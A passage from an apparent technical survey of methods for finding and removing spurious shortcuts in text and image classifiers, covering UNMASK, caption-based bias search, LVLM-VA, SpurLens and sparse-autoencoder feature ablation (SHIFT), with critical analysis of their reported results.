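| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
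| *Never*, *none*, *nothing* or *nowhere* in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| *There*, *was*, *is* or *are* in premise; *no* or *none* in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| *And*, *but* or *however* in premise; *never* or *always* in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
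| Absolute words in both sentences, but negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| *Always*, *all* or *every* in premise; *never*, *none* or *no* in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The list includes the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues described and the negation shortcut from Gururangan and colleagues. The latter group also noticed that neutral hypotheses tend to be long. Papers about these shortcuts were public for years before GPT-4o, so GPT-4o, the proposer, may have reproduced them from its training data. Finding them again shows that the procedure works, but it is weak evidence that the proposer can discover new ones.

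The last row is the paper's main example of a strong correlation that models do not use, but the evidence for this is thin. The reported statistics imply that the pattern occurred in about six held-out pairs, five of them contradictions, as in the example for Fisher's test. Only 27 edited pairs were available to test reliance. The average shift was −7.4 points, about the same as for several confirmed patterns, with a rough 95% interval of −17 to +2. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size would detect such an effect only 34% of the time, but still think the models probably don't rely on the pattern. The code suggests that BERT does. Every pair that matches this pattern also has a word from the negation list in its hypothesis, and BERT relies on that list. It would be odd if BERT stopped doing so whenever the premise contained *all* or *every*.

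The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better supported. For three contradiction patterns, the same edits that lowered BERT's probability by 7 to 10 points changed RoBERTa's by less than 3. Correlations in the training data could not have revealed this difference, because both models were trained on the same data.

RoBERTa's results also make it less likely that flawed edits caused the shifts. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from a dataset of online comments. The edit kept the original label in 94 cases and removed the pattern in 98. Five of the six label changes were in the MultiNLI half, where an edit might weaken *never* to *rarely*. A good model should become less confident when an edit turns a contradiction into something milder. If that happened in a tenth of the pairs and confidence fell by 70 points on each, the average shift would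 be −7 points even with no shortcut. But RoBERTa should have responded to such errors too, and it hardly did on those three patterns.

### Toxic comments and the value of each step

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, each labeled for whether it is toxic and which of eight identity groups it mentions. A model that associates the word "Muslim" with toxicity will flag harmless comments about Muslims. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK without the identity labels. Six of its ten patterns contained identity words, which together covered Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White and LGBTQ, but not male or female. The other four patterns were mentions of social issues such as racism, frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot".

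The simpler alternative is the word statistic that Gururangan and colleagues used, *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))].

The statistic is high when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. On CivilComments, the ten words with the highest scores were all insults and covered none of the identity groups. The statistic also considers only one word at a time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* extends the search to pairs of adjacent words and finds that "a human" suggests entailment and "going to" suggests neutral, but a list of phrases still cannot express how many words two sentences share.

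The code can also help remove the shortcuts. For each pattern, UNMASK selects equal numbers of examples with and without it under every label, so that the pattern no longer predicts the label. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) then retrains only the last layer of the classifier on these balanced examples. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the worst of 16 groups (toxic and non-toxic texts for each of eight identities), with the standard deviation over three runs.

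| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 58.97% ± 1.32 |
| Word statistics | 64.80% ± 6.91 |
| Word statistics, filtered | 68.19% ± 0.85 |
| GPT-4o's proposals, unfiltered | 65.10% ± 4.21 |
| UNMASK, all ten patterns | 70.67% ± 2.79 |
| UNMASK, nine patterns confirmed by separate edits | 71.84% ± 1.94 |

The best result is close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers reported for DFR with hand-labelled groups, and it came with a 1.6-point drop in average accuracy. For the last row, a stricter edit test removed one pattern at a time, and BERT's reliance on interjections was no longer significant.

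The statistical filter accounted for most of the improvement over the unfiltered proposals. The edits added only 1.2 points, well within the variation between runs, and gave no consistent benefit for RoBERTa. So the edits are more useful for finding out what a model does than for deciding what to correct.

UNMASK's advantage over word statistics also depends on the correction method. In a *product of experts*, a small model sees only the suspicious patterns, and the main model trains in combination with it, so the main model gains little from learning the same patterns. With this method, worst-group accuracy was 65.96% using UNMASK's patterns and 69.34% using word statistics. For each of the eight groups mentioned in the comments, UNMASK's version was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Averaged over the 16 combinations of group and toxicity, the two versions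 were nearly equal. A moderator who mainly wants to avoid silencing people who mention their religion might still prefer UNMASK's version.

For MultiNLI, a weighted product of experts worked best. It raised accuracy on HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%, from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. BERT lost no more than 1.2 points on MultiNLI itself. With the ordinary product of experts, UNMASK's patterns averaged 63.8% on HANS over three runs, while word statistics and unfiltered proposals each reached about 60.5% in a single run. This lead of about three points is uncertain, because UNMASK's three runs ranged from 37% to 75% on the pairs that test word overlap directly, and the lowest was below all the alternatives.

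Reducing reliance on a shortcut does not guarantee a better classifier. Retraining BERT's last layer cut the average shift for its confirmed MultiNLI patterns by 62%, but its accuracy in the worst combination of label and negation fell from 62% to 38%.

### The sentiment control

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on SST-2 and IMDB, two datasets of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Almost all the top patterns were lists of sentiment words, such as "terrible" and "excellent", and their odds ratios averaged about 5. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test, with one training run of BERT for each dataset. The test confirmed none of them, with average shifts of −0.26 and −0.67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as the correct outcome, since sentiment words are what the task is supposed to measure.

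The result is compatible with BERT relying on sentiment words, although the paper's appendix describes these as correlations that "models have learned to ignore". Every edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so if GPT-4o removed "terrible" from a negative review, other negative words had to remain or replace it. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves plenty of other evidence of sentiment. Even a program that only counted positive and negative words would show almost no shift, provided that it recognised the replacements.

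Testing whether BERT responds to sentiment words requires edits that change the sentiment. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews with as few changes as possible. To make a review positive, the workers most often added words like "great", "good" and "best". BERT, trained on 19,000 ordinary reviews, correctly classified 93.2% of the originals and 88.3% of the reversed versions. Its predictions therefore follow the sentiment wording, so it relies on that wording in the sense used here.

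The sentiment control still shows that rewriting by GPT-4o does not in itself lower BERT's confidence much, at least on film reviews. That makes the larger shifts on the other tasks more believable.

The CivilComments results contradict the argument that legitimate features will fail the test. Insults are evidence of toxicity, much as "terrible" is evidence of a bad review, yet removing them produced the largest shift of all, −66.8 points for BERT. This is probably because BERT recognises toxicity when there is an obvious insult and misses it in subtler wording. That is a real weakness, but it would be strange to call insults irrelevant to toxicity. An edit that keeps the label tests only whether a model depends on one particular wording.

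The prompt asked for patterns that were not essential to the task, but the method's top candidate shortcuts for sentiment were "excellent" and "awful". A separate language model judge that read this list and the task description before any edits took place would probably have rejected most of the candidates.

A stronger control would include a known shortcut. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens used actors' names in film reviews as one in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, and found parts of the network that push it towards a label before it has processed the whole review. None of UNMASK's top patterns for film reviews involved names. The control could not show whether the test would have caught a true shortcut, because there were none among the patterns.

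Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, had earlier tried to separate sentiment words from shortcuts without using a language model as judge. Their method finds the words that receive the most attention in BERT, then compares two datasets to flag words that matter in only one. "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews, whereas "good" should matter in restaurant reviews too. This comparison would also flag "delicious", a real sentiment word, so the method swaps each word for similar ones and keeps it as a suspect only if the model's accuracy changes enough. Human annotators agreed that 32% of the top 50 suspects were shortcuts for SST-2, 56% for restaurant reviews and 100% for kitchen products.

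The comparison needs a second dataset without the same shortcut. Such a dataset is hard to find for natural language inference because SNLI and MultiNLI share the negation shortcut. UNMASK doesn't need a second dataset, but it depends on the proposer's judgment.

### Patterns in preference data

RewardBench2 is a benchmark for reward models, containing prompts with a better and a worse reply in six categories such as safety and mathematics. Ravuru and Srivastava searched it for patterns that distinguish the preferred replies. They did not test any reward model, so their results concern correlations in the benchmark. A later section covers searches for biases in the reward models themselves.

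In the Focus category, replies of more than 300 words were rejected more often (odds ratio 6.39), and replies with more than three bullet points had a similar odds ratio for rejection. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" appeared more often in preferred replies (odds ratio 22.7). In the Precise_IF category, none of the 95 candidates was significant.

The safety results again show the need for a plausibility judgment. When a prompt asked for personal information, a refusal phrase was associated with the preferred reply, with an odds ratio of 161. But the refusal may be what makes such a reply better. A reward model that rewards any apology has learned a shortcut, while one that rewards refusals of improper requests may be working as intended. Under another heading, the names of the Harry Potter houses were associated with preferred replies. Ravuru and Srivastava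 attribute this to noise in the data, though the names could be correct answers to a question about the books.

### Patterns that code cannot express

UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a line of code can detect. Length, punctuation and particular words are easy to detect this way, but a topic or a tone is harder because it has no fixed vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues give the example of restaurant reviews in which mentions of food usually accompany a positive label. A model can learn to associate food in general with praise, and then misjudge a complaint about a "Thai steak" even if those words never appeared in its training data. Code that searched for a list of dishes would miss some mentions of food, because the list would always be incomplete.

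Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT decide whether each review mentioned a concept. For the concept of service, it matched the human labels 90.4% of the time, compared with an average agreement of 92.9% among five human annotators. Labeling reviews this way lets researchers search for broader features, but the labeling errors carry over into every later statistic.

Corrections can also start from a description in ordinary language. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry* (2026) represents the suspected influences with natural-language prompts and removes the matching part of the classifier's internal representation of each text. It reports an improvement of over 20% in worst-group accuracy on CivilComments compared with standard training. This method avoids code, but it doesn't allow an exact check that a pattern is gone, as editing the sentence does.

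## Proposing and judging shortcuts in image models

A proposer can pick out the word *never* in a sentence, but a photograph is a grid of colour values, and its content has to be put into words before anyone can apply causal common sense to it. The words may come from a caption, a list of objects likely to be in the scene, or a translation of the classifier's internal features. Some language models can also take the picture itself as input, but they can only judge what they recognise in it.

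People used to judge which features of an image model were shortcuts. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for them in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They split a classifier's evidence for each class into components and showed a researcher ten per class, each with the training pictures that activated it most. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it mainly showed something other than the class. This took about 13 hours, and a second person confirmed 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One was the bird feeder in pictures of hummingbirds. Four ImageNet models labelled pictures of feeders as "hummingbird" even when there was no bird.

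Later methods automate parts of this job. They differ most in who or what finally decides that a feature is spurious.

### Searching captions

*Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (Zhang, Fryer and colleagues, 2025) derives features from image captions written by people or by a vision-language model. Software extracts noun phrases from the captions and groups those with similar meanings. For example, "kite flying" and "colorful kites" go into one cluster, and "guys" and "so many people" go into another. Each cluster counts as a feature, and a picture has that feature if its caption contains one of the cluster's phrases.

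The next step measures how strongly two features go together. Let n₁₁ be the number of pictures with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only the first or only the second. The phi coefficient is

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)],

which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. In MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, φ for kites and people was only 0.102, even though 92.4% of the kite pictures included people. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that 4,500 of 10,000 pictures show people and 200 show kites, and that 184 of those 200 show both. Then φ is 0.13, and it would only be 0.16 if every kite picture included a person, because most pictures of people have no kite. Sorting feature pairs by φ, as this method does, can therefore put shortcuts for rare objects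 far down the list.

A classifier trained to recognise kites was 97.9% accurate on pictures with people and 94.7% on pictures without them. Pictures without people may be harder for other reasons, so this gap is weak evidence that the classifier relies on people.

A person, not a language model, judges which correlations are plausible and which are spurious. The "common sense" in the method's name refers to the content of the captions. Zhang and colleagues accept "teeth" with "smile" and "waves" with "ocean", but reject "cat" with "couch" as spurious.

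After someone picks a target and a shortcut, the method changes how often each picture is used in training, so that the shortcut is equally common with and without the target. If 90% of kite pictures and 45% of other pictures include people, training could use the kite pictures without people 5.5 times as often and the kite pictures with people half as often. The table shows accuracy on the combination of target and shortcut where the model does worst. The four rival methods try to infer the bias from a model's behaviour without naming it.

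| Target | Shortcut feature | Standard training | Best of four rivals | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Couch | 84.9% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Television | Chair | 72.6% | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| Umbrella | Person | 76.1% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Kite | Person | 93.7% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Receding hairline | Grey hair | 18.6% | 35.1% | 33.7% |

The gain for kites is tiny. For receding hairlines, one competing method did slightly better than reweighting in the worst group, but its average accuracy over all groups was 52.1%, compared with reweighting's 68.0%.

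*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose shortcuts based on a classifier's mistakes. For each class, it compares the average internal representation of the pictures that the classifier got right with that of the pictures the classifier got wrong. It then retrieves the sentences from captions or radiology reports that best match the difference. GPT-4o uses these sentences, without the pictures, to propose attributes that the classifier may depend on. *LADDER* keeps an attribute if the error rate on pictures of the class that lack it exceeds the overall rate for the class by at least 10%.

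One of the datasets contains chest X-rays, some showing a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors often treat this by inserting a tube into the chest. The retrieved sentences mention such tubes, and the classifier made more errors on patients without a tube. Those patients include the untreated ones, who most need a diagnosis.

This approach uses the error rate to identify shortcuts, but the error rate can't distinguish a shortcut from legitimate evidence. For example, Ghosh and colleagues treat calcifications (small calcium deposits) in mammograms as a shortcut for cancer. Radiologists, however, regard some kinds as a warning sign. A classifier that misses cancers without calcifications has a weakness, but training it to ignore calcifications altogether could make it worse.

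### Translating the classifier's own features

A classifier may ignore most of what a picture's caption mentions. *Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) instead puts into words what the classifier has extracted from the picture. Its method, TExplain, leaves the classifier and a language model unchanged and trains a small network to connect them. The network learns from 14 million captioned pictures to turn the classifier's internal numbers into an input from which the language model can produce the caption. For a new picture, the system generates 1,000 sentences and takes the most frequent words as a description of what the classifier has picked up.

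Taghanaki and colleagues checked this account by adding red apples to every cat picture in a training set of cats and dogs, and to all the test pictures of both animals. "Apple" was a frequent word for cats but not for dogs, so the system does not simply describe everything visible in the picture.

Captions of fish often mention water, so the translator might still learn to produce "water" from any strong sign of a fish. For the fish class in a set of ImageNet pictures, "water" was more prominent than the fish. An intervention on other classes gives better evidence of reliance on backgrounds. When the researchers covered a bird or a car with a piece of its background, the classifier still predicted kinds of birds and vehicles.

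The researchers also used the words to correct a Waterbirds classifier. They used a fixed rule to flag training pictures whose most frequent word was something other than "bird", which made up 29% of the total. They then used a heatmap to find the part of each flagged picture that matched the word, masked that part, and trained the classifier further on the masked pictures. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 78.0% to 88.2%, averaged over three runs. Masking an equal share of randomly chosen pictures raised it to 82.3%, so the words accounted for a little over half of the gain.

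The rule worked because water and trees are the main distractions in this dataset. If the top word had been "beak", the rule would have masked the beak. A judge with information about the task could have told the two cases apart, but TExplain doesn't include one.

### Checking heatmaps against written knowledge

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use a language model as the judge. Their method, LVLM-VA, is for small classifiers in fields like medicine and manufacturing, where an expert can describe each class in a few sentences but has no time to mark up thousands of pictures.

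The method starts with a heatmap that shows how much each pixel raised the score of the correct class. An algorithm groups the pixels with positive contributions into a few clusters by position. GPT-4o, in the role of "Critic", receives the image, the clusters, the correct label and the expert's description of the class, and assesses in writing whether each cluster covers something relevant. GPT-4o, in a second role as "Judge", then turns the assessment into a yes or no for each cluster.

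The rejected clusters form a mask, with Aᵢ = 1 for every pixel i inside them and 0 elsewhere. The classifier then trains further on

loss = classification loss + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²,

added up over the pictures, where xᵢ is the value of pixel i and pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The derivative measures how much the output responds to a small change in the pixel. The second term therefore penalises reliance on rejected regions and leaves the rest of the picture alone. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

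In one test on knee X-rays, Koebler and colleagues added hospital tags (an L or R at the edge of the picture) to 50% of the healthy knees in the training set but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones, so a classifier could learn to treat a tag as a sign of health. They ran the judge on the 256 training pictures the classifier was most confident about, because shortcuts tend to make a classifier confident. Of these, 56% had tags, compared with 25% in a random sample.

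| Model used as Critic and Judge | Rejected clusters that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 ± 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 ± 6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 ± 2 points |

Better judges brought larger gains, although the middle column does not cover tags that the judge missed. The gain with GPT-4o fell to 11 points when ordinary image segmentation replaced the heatmap clusters, because the segments often merged the tag with the knee.

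The second medical test used photographs of skin lesions. Half of the benign lesions in the training set appeared beside coloured bandages, compared with ten of the 1,800 malignant ones. LVLM-VA again improved worst-group accuracy without lowering overall accuracy. Of the three rival methods, one that balances the groups by discarding pictures improved worst-group accuracy more than LVLM-VA on the knee dataset but lost much of its overall accuracy. It also requires knowing which pictures contain the shortcut. Deep Feature Reweighting, which had worked well on online comments, did not help on either dataset.

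Eighteen people with a background in data science agreed with the judge's choice of irrelevant clusters in 88% of cases, but the judgment was fairly easy. In the knee images, GPT-4o could not tell which parts of the joint matter, and most of the clusters it rejected contained part of a tag. In the skin images, it rejected every cluster that didn't cover the lesion, whether or not the cluster contained a bandage. Asking whether a cluster shows part of the object is enough to catch tags and bandages, and probably the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions, but it would not catch a shortcut inside the knee.

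### When the target is a vision-language model

Vision-language models can also have shortcuts. CLIP is a vision-language model that scores how well a picture matches a text, so people can use it to search a photo collection. If they search a collection of faces for "person", every result is correct, so a method that starts from a model's errors cannot find shortcuts there.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, handle this case without labels or a fixed task. One model captions all the pictures, and another extracts features such as "smiling" or "black shirt" from the captions. For each feature, they calculate

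Δ = share of the top-ranked pictures with the feature − share of all pictures with the feature.

To be reported, an association must have a 95% confidence interval for Δ that excludes zero and, usually, a shift of at least five percentage points. For the query "person" on the FairFace dataset, the model AIMv2 favoured Asian women by 18.7 points and smiling people by 12.3.

To check whether such associations came from the models rather than from one dataset, Parent and colleagues repeated the search on UTKFace, another face dataset. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 kept their sign. The exception was in a version of CLIP, which ranked smiling people lower on FairFace (−8.7 points) but slightly higher on UTKFace (+2.0). Some of the others nearly vanished, such as a preference for shirts that fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. The same method produced the captions for both datasets, so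 the same captioning error could have affected both results.

Parent and colleagues argue that a biased captioner does little harm. If the captioner mentions a feature with probability α when it is present and β when it is absent, then on average

observed Δ = (α − β) × true Δ.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a true shift of 20 points appears as 10, but the sign is right whenever α is greater than β. This assumes the captioner is equally reliable on top-ranked pictures and on the rest. Suppose half of the pictures in each group show a smile, and the captioner never falsely reports one. If it detects 80% of the smiles in the top-ranked pictures because they are close-ups, but only 60% in the rest, it will report smiles in 40% of the top-ranked pictures and 30% of the rest, a shift of 10 points where none exists.

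The features also predict which pictures a model will rank in the top 5%. With 16 features, the average AUC was 0.93. On pictures of jewellery, the AUC was also 0.93 with 16 features, compared with 0.80 for the best of four baselines. With only two features, the baseline was ahead (0.63 against 0.56). A legitimate feature would help with this prediction as much as a spurious one. Parent and colleagues leave people to judge whether an association is harmful or relevant.

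*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to propose shortcuts in models that answer questions about pictures. GPT-4 lists things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. It then makes a simple plausibility judgment, answering filtering questions to remove parts of the object itself, such as the screen of a laptop. An object detector finds the pictures with the strongest and weakest signs of each cue, and the target model answers whether the object is present in each picture. *SpurLens* selects the cue with the largest gap between the model's answers on the two sets, so the final decision is statistical. The table gives the results on MS-COCO, averaged over the object classes.

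| Target model | Sees the object when present: with cue | Without cue | Sees the object when absent: with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |

These are all small models, and picking the largest of many gaps exaggerates the average, although the gaps also exceeded a random baseline. The gaps may also arise partly because objects are smaller or partly hidden in the pictures without the cue. The false sightings are harder to dismiss, because the object isn't in the picture at all. One of the cues for LLaVA reporting a bird that wasn't there was a feeder, much like the hummingbird shortcut that people had found in ImageNet.

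Telling the models about a shortcut did not stop them from using it. When Hosseini and colleagues' prompt named the strongest cue, recognition of objects without the cue changed from 91.9% to 88.9% for Qwen2-VL and from 84.7% to 85.6% for Llama. An instruction to avoid misleading backgrounds made false sightings more common, and nearly doubled them for LLaVA. On Waterbirds, however, Roder and Schweighofer's instruction to ignore the background helped a lot. Hosseini and colleagues' results also suggest caution about judges that look at pictures, since they may rely on the same cues as the models they examine.

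*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that corrections applied only while a model is answering leave the learned association in place. Another open problem is whether a model can learn to resist shortcuts it has never encountered. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides a test of this with 1,364 questions about 124 spurious correlations.

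None of these comparisons changes one feature while holding the rest of the picture fixed. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) comes closer to doing this. Its agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes an attribute that the target model may rely on and tests it by generating or editing pictures, for instance by changing the colour of a suit. To check its conclusion, the agent has an image generator make new pictures of the object with and without the attribute. If the target model's scores don't differ enough between the two sets, the agent revises its idea. In one run, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by "educational settings", then found that the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with them.

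The agent also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The agent reports reliance of any kind, so someone still has to decide whether the model should use the attribute. That decision is easy for a self-driving car, which should not rely on crosswalks to detect pedestrians because people also cross the road elsewhere.

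### What the words leave out

Zhang and colleagues measured part of the information that captions leave out. For 20 features, caption mentions had a correlation of only 0.545 with the dataset's own labels. Caption-based estimates of which features occur together were more reliable, with a correlation of 0.781 with label-based estimates, probably because errors on individual pictures partly cancel out.

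This helps only with features that captions sometimes mention. If a caption is no more likely to mention a feature when it is present than when it is absent, then α = β in Parent and colleagues' formula, and the observed shift is zero however large the true shift is. Captions can easily omit textures, faint tints and scanner marks. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) cites pneumonia models that relied on metal tokens in X-rays from different hospitals. A radiologist reporting on the patient's lungs has little reason to mention the token. Koebler and colleagues add that captioning models may fail on medical and industrial pictures unlike those they were trained on, and are poorly suited to capturing slight differences in colour.

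Proposers can also miss features. In SpurLens, GPT-4 filters out cues such as "sunlight" because the object detector would struggle to find them. LVLM-VA needs no caption and could detect a metal token if the heatmap isolated it, but a tint spread over the whole picture would not form a separate cluster.

Captions can also describe an image's colour and how its objects are arranged. Parent and colleagues turned half of a set of television photographs grey and used CLIP to search them for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, and their method correctly named "black-and-white" as the most biased feature. In an artificial dataset, Ghosh and colleagues' method found a shortcut consisting of a yellow box to the left of a red one.

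Ghosh and colleagues filled some of the gaps by also giving the language model the patient data and technical headers stored with medical images. This revealed biases linked to age, breast implants, the viewing angle, and a setting that determines whether low pixel values appear dark or bright.

Zheng and colleagues look for shortcuts without describing them in words. They search a classifier's internal representations for patterns shared by pictures that belong to different classes but receive the same label from the classifier. They then retrain its last layer so that these patterns no longer predict the label. This can in principle remove a shortcut that nobody could name, but it leaves nothing for a person or a language model to judge. If the classifier mistakes a long-legged landbird for a waterbird, the method could treat the bird's legs as a shortcut just as easily as the water behind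 it.

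## Judging the features found inside a network

The target model's internal activity contains everything the model can use, including shortcuts that no one mentioned in a caption or thought to write code to detect. To remove shortcuts, researchers break this activity into features, have a person or a language model judge from descriptions of the features which ones are irrelevant to the task, and switch those off.

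### From numbers to features

The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the list of numbers x at one point in the network as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a fixed pattern of numbers that stands for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part the autoencoder did not reconstruct. To switch off a feature, a researcher sets its f to zero and runs the rest of the network on the altered numbers.

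Suppose a classifier labels biographies as "nurse" when its total evidence is above zero and as "professor" otherwise. In the biography of a male nurse, a feature for nursing terms adds 2.0 and a feature for male pronouns subtracts 3.6. The total is −1.6, which gives a 17% probability of "nurse". Removing the pronoun feature raises the total to 2.0 and the probability to 88%.

The same operation measures reliance:

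effect of feature i = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x),

where m can be the classifier's error, −log p(correct label). This measures the effect of the feature itself, which may not be what its description says it is.

### The biography experiment

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* as SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They used Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

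The classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Since the four groups were equal in size, these figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the time on female professors and male nurses.

Marks and colleagues next estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. An exact test would need a separate run for every feature, so they used an approximation that handles many features at once. The 67 features with the largest effects formed a "circuit". For each feature, they read the passages of general web text and other documents that activated it most strongly, and looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of these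 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

| Method | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Similarity to 20 chosen words | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
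| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did not need examples that separated profession from gender. Marks and colleagues used male nurses and female professors only to measure the result, not to choose the features or retrain the classifier. Nothing in the training data indicated whether the classifier should use profession or gender, so the people who judged the 67 features had to supply that information.

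The retraining is a useful check on those judgments. It adjusted only the final classifier, using the same male professors and female nurses as before. Gender still predicted every label, so any strong gender feature the researchers had missed could have restored the shortcut. Instead, the match with gender fell slightly, to 52.0%, close to the 50% expected if gender had no influence.

One comparison method, which had access to gender labels for all four groups, switched off the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender. It had the same average accuracy as SHIFT without retraining. Its reported worst-group accuracy of 62.9% is much lower, but that figure must be a mistake if the groups were equal in size. The other two figures reported for the method imply an average accuracy of 84.2% on male nurses and female professors, so if one of those groups were at 62.9%,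 the other would be at 105.5%. If the worst group were male professors or female nurses instead, the impossible figure would be even higher. Average accuracy is therefore the safer comparison.

The method depends on features that people can understand. Marks and colleagues also tried to judge individual neurons, the network's basic units, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Volunteers with a background in machine learning rated the main features in the biography circuit an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for neurons. Removing neurons worked poorly even when gender labels guided the choice of which ones to remove.

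The SHIFT experiment was an easy case for a judge because gender and profession are distinct ideas, a person can read 67 descriptions in an afternoon, and the researchers had built the gender shortcut into the data. SHIFT does not require anyone to know the shortcut beforehand, but the experiment did not test a judge who didn't know it.

### Replacing the person with a language model

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated the judgment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They wanted to compare autoencoders. A good one should put gender and profession into separate features, so that removing one leaves the other intact.

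The researchers selected the features with the most influence on a biased classifier. For each feature, they gave Claude the five passages that activated the feature most and the five words the feature promoted most. Claude then scored the feature from 0 to 4 for its relation to each concept on a list, such as "gender", "professor" and "nurse". The researchers switched off the features that Claude considered unrelated to the concept they wanted to keep.

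Claude often gave a 0 to features that were in fact related to a concept. Such a mistake could remove something the classifier needs, so the researchers counted even a score of 1 as related. They also compared Claude's scores with their own labels for 60 examples, using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The result was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, these values would mean Claude and the researchers agreed 72% of the time on gender and 79% on profession. The researchers had improved the prompt by studying disagreements, apparently on the same 60 examples, so agreement on new features may be lower.

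Across many autoencoders, the scores before and after Claude's filtering had a correlation of 0.81, so autoencoders that did well without the filter usually did well with it. This supports leaving out the filter when the aim is to rank autoencoders. But it is not evidence that Claude judged the features correctly, because a filter that accepted every feature would have produced a correlation of 1.

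Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for autoencoders, did leave out the judge, citing its cost and possible biases. They train a second classifier to predict the spurious label, such as gender, and switch off the features that contribute most to it. The score is

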